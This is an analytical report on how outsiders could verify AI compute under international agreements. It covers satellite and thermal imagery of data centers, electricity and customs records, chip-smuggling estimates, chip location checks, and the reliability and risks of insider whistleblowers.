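In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100-megawatt site in Ajman and said that work had begun. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed a marked-out perimeter and disturbed ground, which agreed with the announcement. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and later images show the steelwork only nearing completion on 22 August. The later images are stronger evidence, because the builders had 18 days to work between the 3 April image and the press release. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something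 else by "steel structures".

Khazna originally promised that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025, it was saying that the first phase would be ready in December 2026, which is much more realistic, according to the study. An outsider could have predicted the delay from free or cheap satellite images. But the images were informative largely because Khazna had announced dates for a known site, and a government with a secret site would not announce any.

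The second site is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published an image that labelled two of its substations with capacities of 8 and 150 megawatts. A third substation looked about as large as the bigger one, so the study estimated that it could also supply roughly 150 megawatts. That matched the utility's announcement that xAI would receive another 150 megawatts in the autumn of 2025. This worked only because the utility had published the larger substation's capacity. Epoch's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

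According to the study, photographs from a chartered plane also showed 35 gas turbines at the site by April 2025, although xAI had permission for only 15 temporary ones. The study calls this a clear violation. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. By July it had approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. This is the best example of overhead images revealing a rule violation at an AI data center. It required a public permit that limited the number of turbines, a plane that was free to fly past, and residents who could complain safely. A closed state would probably allow none of these.

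### A small test of image-recognition software

The threshold of about 10 megawatts for finding unhidden sites comes from a test of software that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, released in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the software recognised every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. They do not give the total size of the sample.

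Four sites are too few to show that small data centers are undetectable. If the software could recognise half of them, it would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the software might begin to work at 4 megawatts or at 9. A megawatt supports roughly 700 to 1,000 H100s on the assumptions used earlier, so this gap covers clusters of a few thousand chips.

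How much the perfect score above 10 megawatts means depends on how many sites were tested. With ten sites, it would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true detection rate as low as 74%. With 50, the lower limit would be about 94%. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-positive rate for the software, and a program that called every building a data center would score 100% too. The sites were presumably already known, because otherwise nobody could have listed their capacity, so the test provides little evidence about hidden sites.

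Recognising a data center in an image is also easier than searching a whole country for one. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. It describes automatic detection as still mostly conceptual. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) expect rogue data centers to be hard to detect, and they recommend tracking the chips.

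All these methods work less well if a state hides the site. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a rich state could build an underwater data center, but that this is less likely than an underground or disguised site on land.

### Whether a site is running

Ordinary satellite images are more useful for tracking a data center's construction than its operation. A finished data center looks much the same whether its racks are full or empty, and cars in the car park suggest only that staff are there. Thermal infrared sensors can help because a site's chillers and substations become warmer than their surroundings when the site starts operating.

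Most of the public claims for this method come from SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises investors proof that a site has gone live, often days or weeks before any public announcement. Its example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, in which the active parts of the electrical yard stand out.

In December 2025 SatVu described the Rockdale image as showing "near-real-time activity", but the trade publication Payload reported that the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, took it before its camera failed. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* adds that SatVu did not disclose which facility the image showed, so an outsider cannot compare the heat with the site's known power use. SatVu advertised continuous monitoring in January 2026, but it appears to have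 had no working satellite of its own at the time, since its second launched on 30 March.

People who don't sell thermal images have provided better evidence that heat can show whether a site is running. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes an experiment in which imagery analysts and student researchers combined thermal satellite images with ordinary ones and open sources. They concluded that a dormant North Korean nuclear reactor was probably operating again. Epoch's researchers sometimes use thermal images from drones to tell when a data center has started operating.

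The reactor is a reasonable comparison for an AI site that outsiders have already found, because in both cases the analyst knows what the building is for and wants to know whether it is active. The comparison is less useful for finding unknown sites. One SatVu image covers 16 square kilometres, so covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would take about 600,000 images. Heat, like power draw, also doesn't show what kind of computation is running, so an AI cluster could look much like the Rockdale mine.

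### Electricity records

Meter readings give an analyst a site's actual power use, rather than the maximum implied by the number of cooling units. The difference is often large. Epoch estimates that the data centers it covers use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average. Months of readings would also show when the site started up and whether it later expanded.

Electricity records are less useful for identifying the type of site. Investigators would look for a high load that stays almost level day and night, since most commercial buildings use much more power by day. But Koopmanschap and Barten list many other customers with level loads, including cold stores, telephone exchanges, smelters, paper mills and chip factories. Bitcoin mines are probably the hardest to distinguish from AI clusters. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United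 States with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A search for level loads above 10 megawatts would pick up many of them.

*Certificates without Electrons* (2026), a paper on the effects of AI's electricity demand, is more optimistic. It says that AI work, especially large training runs, uses electricity in a sustained, heavy pattern that differs markedly from that of ordinary cloud computing and storage. The paper makes this point to explain why it relies on a commercial database that labels AI data centers, and it does not compare AI work with bitcoin mines or smelters. If the pattern is real, it would help a verifier who already knows that a building is a data center.

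Electricity records are hard to get. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation, and in China the state owns the main grid companies. A foreign analyst would have to rely on figures from the government she suspects, or on an employee who copies the files. Copying them may be as dangerous for the employee as leaking from the data center.

### False alarms and the people who check them

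Suppose a state has 100,000 industrial buildings and 20 of them contain undeclared clusters. Software flags all 20, but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are invented, and generous given the tests so far. The software would flag about 1,000 harmless buildings along with the 20 real sites, so only about 2% of the flagged buildings would contain undeclared clusters.

The flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 100, but it raises the analyst's starting odds of about 1 to 5,000 only to about 1 to 50. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would leave 100 false alarms, and about one flagged building in six would then be real.

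An error rate of 1% would also be hard to establish in a closed state, since someone has to know which buildings are harmless. Researchers have this problem even with open records. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) screened data centers for signs of AI use and treated those without public evidence as unknown, because a site may use AI without disclosing it. It presents the result as a way to produce a list with a higher share of AI sites, and does not claim that the model can determine whether a particular site uses AI.

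Governments had the same problem when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a comprehensive ban required inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept two or three. War on the Rocks argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that inspections created opportunities for espionage as well as reassurance. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. The comparison holds for calculating false alarms, but analysts can re-examine a data center for years, whereas a tremor ends in minutes.

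The analyst can then recheck the 1,000 flagged buildings from abroad by buying sharper images, looking into their construction history and ordering thermal images of the most suspicious. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, so 1,000 might cost around a million dollars, which a government can afford more easily than a nonprofit. If these checks cleared 95% of the harmless buildings, about 50 would remain along with the real sites, and the analyst would want someone to visit them.

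Satellite images can alert nuclear inspectors to changes at a facility (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021), and the inspectors often have a right to enter it. Nobody has that right at an undeclared data center in a state outside any agreement. The federation's study recommends comparing satellite images with ground photographs, videos and blueprints. This is sensible in Memphis, where an environmental group could charter a plane. In a closed state, it may mean asking a resident to photograph a fence or ask a contractor what is behind it, and either act may break mapping or secrecy laws.

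The risk grows with the number of visits. Suppose each visit carries a 1% chance that the police detain the visitor. Visiting all 1,020 flagged buildings would lead to about ten detentions on average, nearly all at harmless buildings. Visiting only 70 would still carry about a 50% chance of at least one detention. The analyst who drew up the list faces little of this danger, so she may not consider it when she decides how many false alarms to accept. Better software and a second round of images are worth paying for partly because they reduce the number of visits.

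Visiting a suspected site can be dangerous even if no AI training happens there. The building may be an illegal bitcoin mine or a factory that makes weapons parts, and a guard who finds a stranger taking photographs has no reason to care what the stranger was looking for. Remote work can also be dangerous, because some analysts live in the country they study or have relatives there.

### Who can withhold the images

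Commercial companies supply the images used to estimate power. Epoch buys most of its satellite images through a reseller, SkyWatch, from companies such as Vantor and Airbus, and also uses aerial photographs from Vexcel. Globaia says it could not reproduce Epoch's site photographs because their licences are commercial, so it made its own views from free European images. Other researchers can read Epoch's figures, but they may have to buy the images themselves to check how it counted the fans.

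Old images are also easier to get for some places than for others. *Coverage Biases in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Musienko, Jacquet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes opportunities to order new images of a place from the stock of historic ones. A verifier needs both. She can order a new image of a suspicious building, but if nobody photographed the site during construction, she cannot see the foundations or the order in which the equipment arrived.

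Governments can also restrict the supply of satellite images. American satellite operators need a federal licence, under which the government can limit what they collect or sell for reasons of national security. This power is called shutter control, but the government can get a similar result without it. In March 2025, because of a political dispute, it briefly suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images that it had been providing through a government programme. Ukraine was at war and relied on such images. The supplier, Maxar (whose satellite imagery business is now called Vantor), could still sell images to other customers.

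An organisation checking AI sites would be in a similar position if a friendly government paid for its images. It could lose access to them if that government wanted to protect a negotiation, or if the suspicious site turned out to belong to an ally. Buying from suppliers in several countries would reduce the risk, though any supplier may have a government customer it doesn't want to offend. Without the paid images, an analyst could still use free Sentinel-2 images to date the construction of a large site, but not to count its cooling fans.

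Access to thermal images is even more vulnerable, because few companies sell them at a resolution that can distinguish one building's equipment from another's. Customers can lose access even if no government intervenes. When HotSat-1's camera failed, SatVu's customers had to wait for a replacement satellite to reach orbit before they could get new images.

Satellite image suppliers also serve data center operators. Vantor (2026) offers operators regular images of their own sites, with software that detects new activity nearby and changes in how people reach the site. A closed state might not be able to buy this service, but it could do the same with its own satellites, or more cheaply with roadside cameras. Such monitoring could then flag a local partner who drives past the same building three times to help a foreign analyst.

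## Chip production, trade and purchasing records

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it, and each company records what it receives and ships. Most of these records are private, but an investigator with access to them learns the type and number of chips, which satellite images cannot show. The records are less informative about where the chips went after the sale.

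### From the factory to the rack

TSMC makes the processors on silicon discs called wafers, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then joins processors and memory in one package through a process called CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to CoWoS at a comparable scale. The finished chips go to server assemblers such as Supermicro, which often put eight in a server. Cloud companies and other owners buy the servers directly or through distributors, and may take weeks or months to install them.

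| Step | Records | Who can usually read them |
|---|---|---|
| Making processors | wafer orders, counts of working processors | TSMC and the chip's designer |
| Making memory | sales by customer and memory type | the memory makers and their customers |
| Packaging and testing | number of finished chips, serial numbers | TSMC, its contractors and the designer |
| Server assembly | orders and serial numbers for each server | the assembler and its customer |
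| Sale and shipping | invoices, export licences, customs declarations | the companies and governments; data firms sell some customs records |
| Installation | tenders, project approvals, warranty records | the owner and the seller; governments publish some tenders and approvals |

Only a few companies carry out the early steps of chip production, so a verifier with access to their books could count chips in several ways and compare the results. One way is to check memory, because each chip model needs a fixed amount. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Suppose memory makers had delivered 2.88 million gigabytes for B300s. That is enough for 10,000 chips, so if Nvidia reported making only 8,000, it would have to account for the remaining memory. Some of it might be in stock or have been faulty.

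Most of these companies' factories are in places such as Taiwan and South Korea, so the state under suspicion cannot refuse access to them. But no agreement obliges the companies to show their records to a verifier, and outside researchers have to rely on estimates. Epoch AI publishes quarterly estimates of the processor wafers, packaging and memory that the leading chip designers use. Small errors in such estimates matter, because 1% of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, enough for two very large clusters.

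### Chips that China makes itself

Counting foreign suppliers' output misses the Ascend AI chips that SMIC makes for Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, puts shipments at 507,000 units in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. No foreign inspector has the right to count SMIC's wafers, so outsiders cannot check these figures against the factory's own.

A count of Nvidia's sales would miss sites such as Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site holds Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier, that many H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days. The Ascend chips might take longer, because their rated speed may overstate their actual speed.

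A state that avoids trade records by using its own chips needs about twice as much power and cooling for the same computation, which makes its data centers easier to find by satellite. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of IT power, compared with roughly 790 to 1,240 at the American sites in the earlier table.

China still produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. These estimates are reassuring on the race view but not on the threshold view, because Horinger alone is large enough for a fast training run of 10^26 FLOP. A verifier would learn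 more by tracking the memory and chipmaking machines that enter China than by counting finished chips.

### What the count of 20.2 million contains

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million frontier chips comes from Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025. The unit is almost certainly the H100-equivalent, not the physical chip, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents and roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. A count of physical chips would produce a different number. For example, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, a cloud company, had about 520,000 Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 852,000 H100s.

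| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI names | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese customers, as one group | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Other owners | 3.36 | 17% |

Epoch AI estimated who owns the 15.7 million H100-equivalents from sales and spending figures, without tracing individual chips. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides this revenue among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the shares to fit what each company spends on equipment. This adjustment raised Meta's 2025 share from about 11% to about 13%. An error of one percentage point in a company's share of Nvidia's sales would assign well over 100,000 H100-equivalents to the wrong owner.

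This method works well enough for its purpose, comparing Google with Microsoft, but it was not designed to find a hidden cluster. It leaves out Nvidia's unsold stock, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. It also assumes that none of the sales Nvidia attributed to its largest customers were diverted to China.

The Chinese figure of 1.12 million includes Huawei's chips but not smuggled ones. Nvidia's official sales account for about 400,000 of it, and the rest, almost two-thirds, came mostly from Huawei. A Federal Reserve (2026) note treats data on China's verified computing systems as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

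Smuggled chips are probably counted in the group of other owners, since smugglers appear to buy mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a fifth of that group's total.

Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not the developer that uses them, and does not try to identify their country. When Epoch could name the owners of 78% of the total, it had identified the sites of only 15%. It has since identified the sites of 45% of a larger total.

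The user of the chips may be in a third place. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centers, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). They planned to take the models home. Even if every invoice and customs form for those chips was accurate, an investigator who read them all would not have learned that a Chinese company was training on the chips.

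The total is also out of date. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's stock grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Unless tracing improved, the number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for would grow from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

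In October 2026 Epoch AI published another count, which uses customs records to track where chips went rather than who owns them. It puts 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Adding the central smuggling estimate to the 1.12 million would give China nearly 9% of the older total, so smuggling could explain most of the gap between 5.5% and 10%. But the two counts use different methods and cover different periods, so the match may be partly coincidence.

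### Approvals and tenders

Chinese local governments publish some of the paperwork for the data center projects they approve, and buyers issue tenders that specify the equipment they want. These documents can list the chip model, quantity and site together, which no trade record does.

In 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify 39 planned data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, the plans called for more than 115,000 H100 and H200 chips, which American rules then barred from China. About 70% of the capacity was to go to one state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. Nyocor, the company behind one of the larger remaining projects, listed 625 servers with eight H100s each, starting with 250 servers.

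Bloomberg could not confirm that the operators had obtained the chips or explain how they would get them. People familiar with American investigations told its reporters that they knew of some banned Nvidia hardware in China but had not heard of these projects. They doubted that any network could supply over 100,000 restricted chips to one country. Two former senior officials estimated that about 25,000 such chips were already in China.

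That doubt about quantity is now much weaker, because the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 290,000 H100-equivalents, more than ten times the officials' figure. This makes the plans more believable, but it is not evidence that any of the chips reached Yiwu. Local officials may approve ambitious projects that never get built, and a developer may list the best chip on the market to attract investors or support.

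The buyer had little reason to hide the banned chips from a Chinese county government. The ban is American, and selling the chips inside China is legal, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out. A secret state programme would be more careful about naming its chips, so a search of tenders is much better at finding breaches of foreign export controls than at finding a training run that Beijing wants to conceal.

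*Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026) used the same kind of source on a larger scale. Kondi works for C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. The study reviewed about 420,000 projects that authorities in Xinjiang had approved, selected those that mentioned data centers, and mapped the companies behind them. It found references to American and Taiwanese technology in data center projects across the region.

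The documents can be very detailed. In October 2024, for example, a vocational school in Yanqi contracted for a surveillance system costing 796,900 yuan, or about $113,000. The documents list ten desktop computers with Nvidia graphics cards for facial recognition and specify the processor model. But they name an Nvidia card and an AMD card as alternatives for dormitory monitoring, so a reader cannot tell which one the school bought.

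The cards in the Yanqi project are consumer models below the export-control threshold. Kondi uses the case to argue that export controls miss much surveillance technology, and it supports that argument well. But the school would be a false positive for an analyst looking for AI training. A search for "data center" and "Nvidia" can return a school's face scanners as well as a cluster of 80,000 chips, so the analyst has to filter by model and quantity. Kondi also warns against inferring wider patterns from the case studies.

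### Trade records

Customs records let an investigator follow a shipment between named companies. *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the research group All Eyes on Wagner, identified six shipments of A100 and H100 chips to two Chinese companies. In one case, the chips went from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to a Vietnamese company with almost the same name as the Chinese buyer.

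This is good evidence, but it covers a very small quantity. The six shipments were worth $642,060 in total, enough to buy about 26 H100s at $25,000 each, the price that some other smuggling cases imply. Tracing a large cluster this way would require thousands of such shipments, or a few very large ones that were accurately labelled.

Customs labels can be too broad to show what was shipped, even without fraud. Most countries classify goods with the same international codes, and heading 8471 covers everything from laptops to AI servers, as Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes. A jump in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia under this heading may therefore reflect AI servers, office computers or both.

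Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can reveal signs of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. One would expect this gap if smugglers misdeclared servers when they left Malaysia but declared them honestly in China, where they had no reason to hide them.

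Trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a Singapore distributor, which then sells it to China, the server can appear in one set of figures and not the other. Epoch AI claims only that the data are consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Such monitoring would help show which explanation is right.

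### Estimates of smuggling and the cases behind them

Epoch AI's estimate combines two ways of measuring the same chips. The first adds up cases outside China in which chips allegedly left legitimate supply chains, which gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells, which gives a median of about 700,000.

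| Estimate | Period | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, starts from work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's model of the black market also follows the think tank's. If the think tank was wrong about how much a typical seller moves, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

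There is little evidence on sellers. In 2024 New York Times reporters found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11, while the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. Epoch AI allows for between 20 and 200 sellers in 2025, and for most of the period it assumes that each moved between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

The largest unknown in estimates of chip smuggling is the share that anyone detects. Epoch AI estimates that share at between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had documented 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at 80% detection and a million at 10%.

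Two cases account for 89% of the documented total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counts 141,000 for the Supermicro case and 111,000 for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. No court has established either figure. A plea deal involving a company called Hao Global supports the claim that 1,776 H100s reached China, but that is less than 1% of the total.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected to Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers. The indictment did not name the company, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Prosecutors allege that the buyer on paper was another firm, which could not have stored or used so many servers, and that brokers then moved most of them to China. A verifier who can see both a buyer's orders and its buildings can look for buyers with far more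 chips than they could house.

Sources disagree on the value of the servers that the indictment says reached China. Epoch AI reports $510 million between April and May 2025, but FDD reports $150 million for the same months. One of them may have transposed the digits. American officials had held up shipments to the front company long before the indictment appeared, so outsiders who rely on court records learn of a scheme late.

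The allegation against Megaspeed comes from comparing its purchases with its installed equipment. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could have gone to China, but some could have been in storage or in transit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. C4ADS (2026) says the company's complex ownership may include ties to China.

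C4ADS made its own count of diverted chips from trade data and six months of government records, including only chips that the documents explicitly mention. It says the count almost certainly understates the true volume. Private messages can fill in what such documents omit. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports on texts about shipments to China and Russia. But investigators usually need a warrant, a seized phone or a cooperative insider to read such messages.

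### Chips that report their location

Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if chips could prove their location. In the scheme described earlier, a server times a chip's reply to work out the chip's maximum distance. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it, which rules out China but not southern Malaysia.

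The test can show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because an owner can always delay the reply. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Malaysia with a slow connection or from one in Beijing. A chip that stops replying may be in China, broken, or disconnected for security. Its last confirmed location would still give an investigator a place to start.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes building the location check into new chips or adding a second processor beside existing ones. Either way, the verifier must be sure that every chip leaves the factory with a working version and a key that nobody can extract. Millions of older chips have no such protection, and Huawei has no reason to add an American location check to its chips.

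The US Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have made location checks a condition for exporting advanced chips and required sellers to tell the Commerce Department about any credible evidence of diversion. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that can help data center operators see where their chips are. It may help an honest cloud company notice a theft, but an owner who plans to move the chips can decline to install it.

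China has objected to such features. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A government has a security reason to object to foreign-controlled functions in its data centers, but the same objection would also help it hide a secret cluster. China later restricted H20 imports, so its objections may also lead buyers to domestic chips that no foreign server can locate.

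### Records that close after publication

Foreign researchers can read Chinese tenders and company registers only as long as China lets them. In 2022 and 2023, users abroad lost access to some company information in commercial databases such as Qichacha and Wind. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended many foreign subscribers' access to theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that American think-tank studies built on open Chinese sources had helped prompt the restrictions.

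The closure was incomplete, since Kondi could still study approvals from 2024 and 2025. But a researcher who publishes a finding shows both the authorities and smugglers which records made it possible. A shell company named in a report can then close and reopen under another name.

Closed records also make an empty search less informative. In the earlier example, an analyst thought there was a 10% chance that a hidden cluster existed, and a 60% chance that she would find purchase records if it did. An empty search would lower her estimate to about 4%. If restrictions cut her chance of finding the records to 10%, an empty search would lower it only to about 9%. If she did not know that the database had started hiding records from foreign users, she would wrongly lower her estimate to about 4%.

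Researchers can save dated copies of documents when they first find them, preferably with a second organisation, so that they can prove what a page contained after it disappears. They can also describe a finding without naming the portal it came from, though this makes the claim harder for others to check. Neither precaution helps with records published after a portal closes to them. They could ask a partner in China with a local phone number, who may still be able to open these records, but Chinese authorities have detained corporate investigators and some supply-chain inquiries may be illegal.

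## Reports from insiders and their reliability

Images and purchase records can show that a building contains chips, but someone who works there may know what the chips are for and how long a training run has lasted. She may also know whether her managers have told staff to describe the run as something else. Outsiders have hardly any other way to learn that the owner intends to hide it, because an undeclared cluster looks the same from above whether its owner forgot to file a form or is deliberately breaking an agreement.

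### What different insiders know

Baker and colleagues list many people who would have useful information about a hidden cluster: AI researchers, the officials who ordered the project, builders, maintenance workers, guards, suppliers, and finance and legal staff. Few of them would know everything about the project. An electrician can report the power load but may believe the site is used for weather forecasting. A researcher who works remotely may know the size of the training run but not which city the chips are in.

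An insider can also expose a violation without knowing it. Suppose a state declares that a cluster spent March answering customers' queries. An engineer who spent March training a model on that cluster can contradict the declaration just by describing her work. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read the declarations that concern their own jobs, on a supervised computer whose screen neither side's representative can see.

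### What the AI verification papers propose

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include protection for whistleblowers, and four include interviews or human intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, has the fullest legal text. It would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, along with family members and close associates whom a disclosure puts at risk.

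| Proposal | What it needs from the state being checked |
|---|---|
| Cash rewards | nothing, if the informant can safely collect the money |
| Anonymous online reporting | no formal consent, but the state can block the site or watch the sender |
| Asylum | no formal consent, but the informant has to get out |
| Regular private meetings with the verifier | consent |
| Staff interviews | consent |
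| A ban on retaliation | consent, and good faith afterwards |

Private meetings are the most carefully designed of these. Baker and colleagues point out that encryption does not protect an employee if a camera is filming her or someone has tampered with her computer. They propose that the employer regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the verifier has secured, with every visit lasting the same time so that a whistleblower would not stand out. The state could send impostors or leave out the people who know most. To detect this, the verifier could check publications and social media and test whether visitors know what their jobs require.

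The draft treaty is weaker on interviews. It lets a researcher's home state oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, and a researcher is unlikely to describe a secret project in front of her own government's officials. The draft also makes mistreatment of whistleblowers a violation, but a government can charge a whistleblower with tax fraud and deny that the charge is connected to her disclosure. Still, the draft would give whistleblowers more protection than nuclear informants have. The commentary notes that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's safeguards protect an informant from her own government.

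*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. That is plausible for opening an office and hiring interviewers. But the programme also needs reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance, and these are much harder to build in a state that has not agreed to the programme.

### Dimona and Natanz

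The closest historical record comes from weapons programmes and detention camps, where insiders mostly acted without any formal programme behind them.

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre until 1985, secretly took about 60 photographs there. He told the Sunday Times that an underground plant was separating plutonium for bombs, and his figures implied that Israel had enough for 100 to 200 warheads. The newspaper had been fooled by the forged Hitler diaries in 1983. It asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, to question Vanunu at length, and it showed the photographs to other specialists. It published the story on 5 October 1986, a little over a month after its reporter first met him.

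By then Vanunu was a prisoner. An Israeli agent had persuaded him to fly to Rome on 30 September, where other agents drugged him and shipped him to Israel. The checking may have contributed to his capture, because the Sunday Times and a rival newspaper both contacted Israeli officials before publication, though Israel may already have known about him. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial. He served 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel has barred him from leaving the country since his release in 2004.

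Vanunu's account of the plant has held up better than the warhead total, which many analysts now put at about 90. He had seen the equipment himself, but the total depended on assumptions about years of production. An AI engineer's account may have the same weakness if she extrapolates from her own team's work to the whole programme. Server racks look much alike whatever they are computing, so her photographs would be weaker evidence than his, and she would need logs or code.

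The disclosure of Natanz was easier to check, although its original source is harder to trace. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Arak and Natanz, and described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published satellite images and judged that Natanz was probably for enriching uranium. IAEA officials visited the site in February 2003 and saw a pilot plant with about 160 centrifuges.

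The council said the information came from its own network inside Iran. Some journalists have reported that American intelligence already knew about the site and that Israel gave the council the information. Nobody has publicly identified an insider, so outsiders cannot say what happened to the source, or whether there was only one. The dispute over the source did little to weaken the claim, because anyone could look at the location and the IAEA eventually got access.

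In 2015 the council announced another secret enrichment site, near Tehran. Independent analysts found that the council's picture of a heavy door matched one on an Iranian company's website, and that the location did not look like an enrichment plant. A group that passes on other people's reports may have an excellent source for one site and a poor one for another.

### The Xinjiang documents

Satellite images had shown walls and watchtowers around new compounds in Xinjiang, which the Chinese government called voluntary training centers. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, leaked official documents that included a manual with orders for staff to prevent escapes and keep the camps secret. These orders were direct evidence of purpose and concealment that the images could not have provided.

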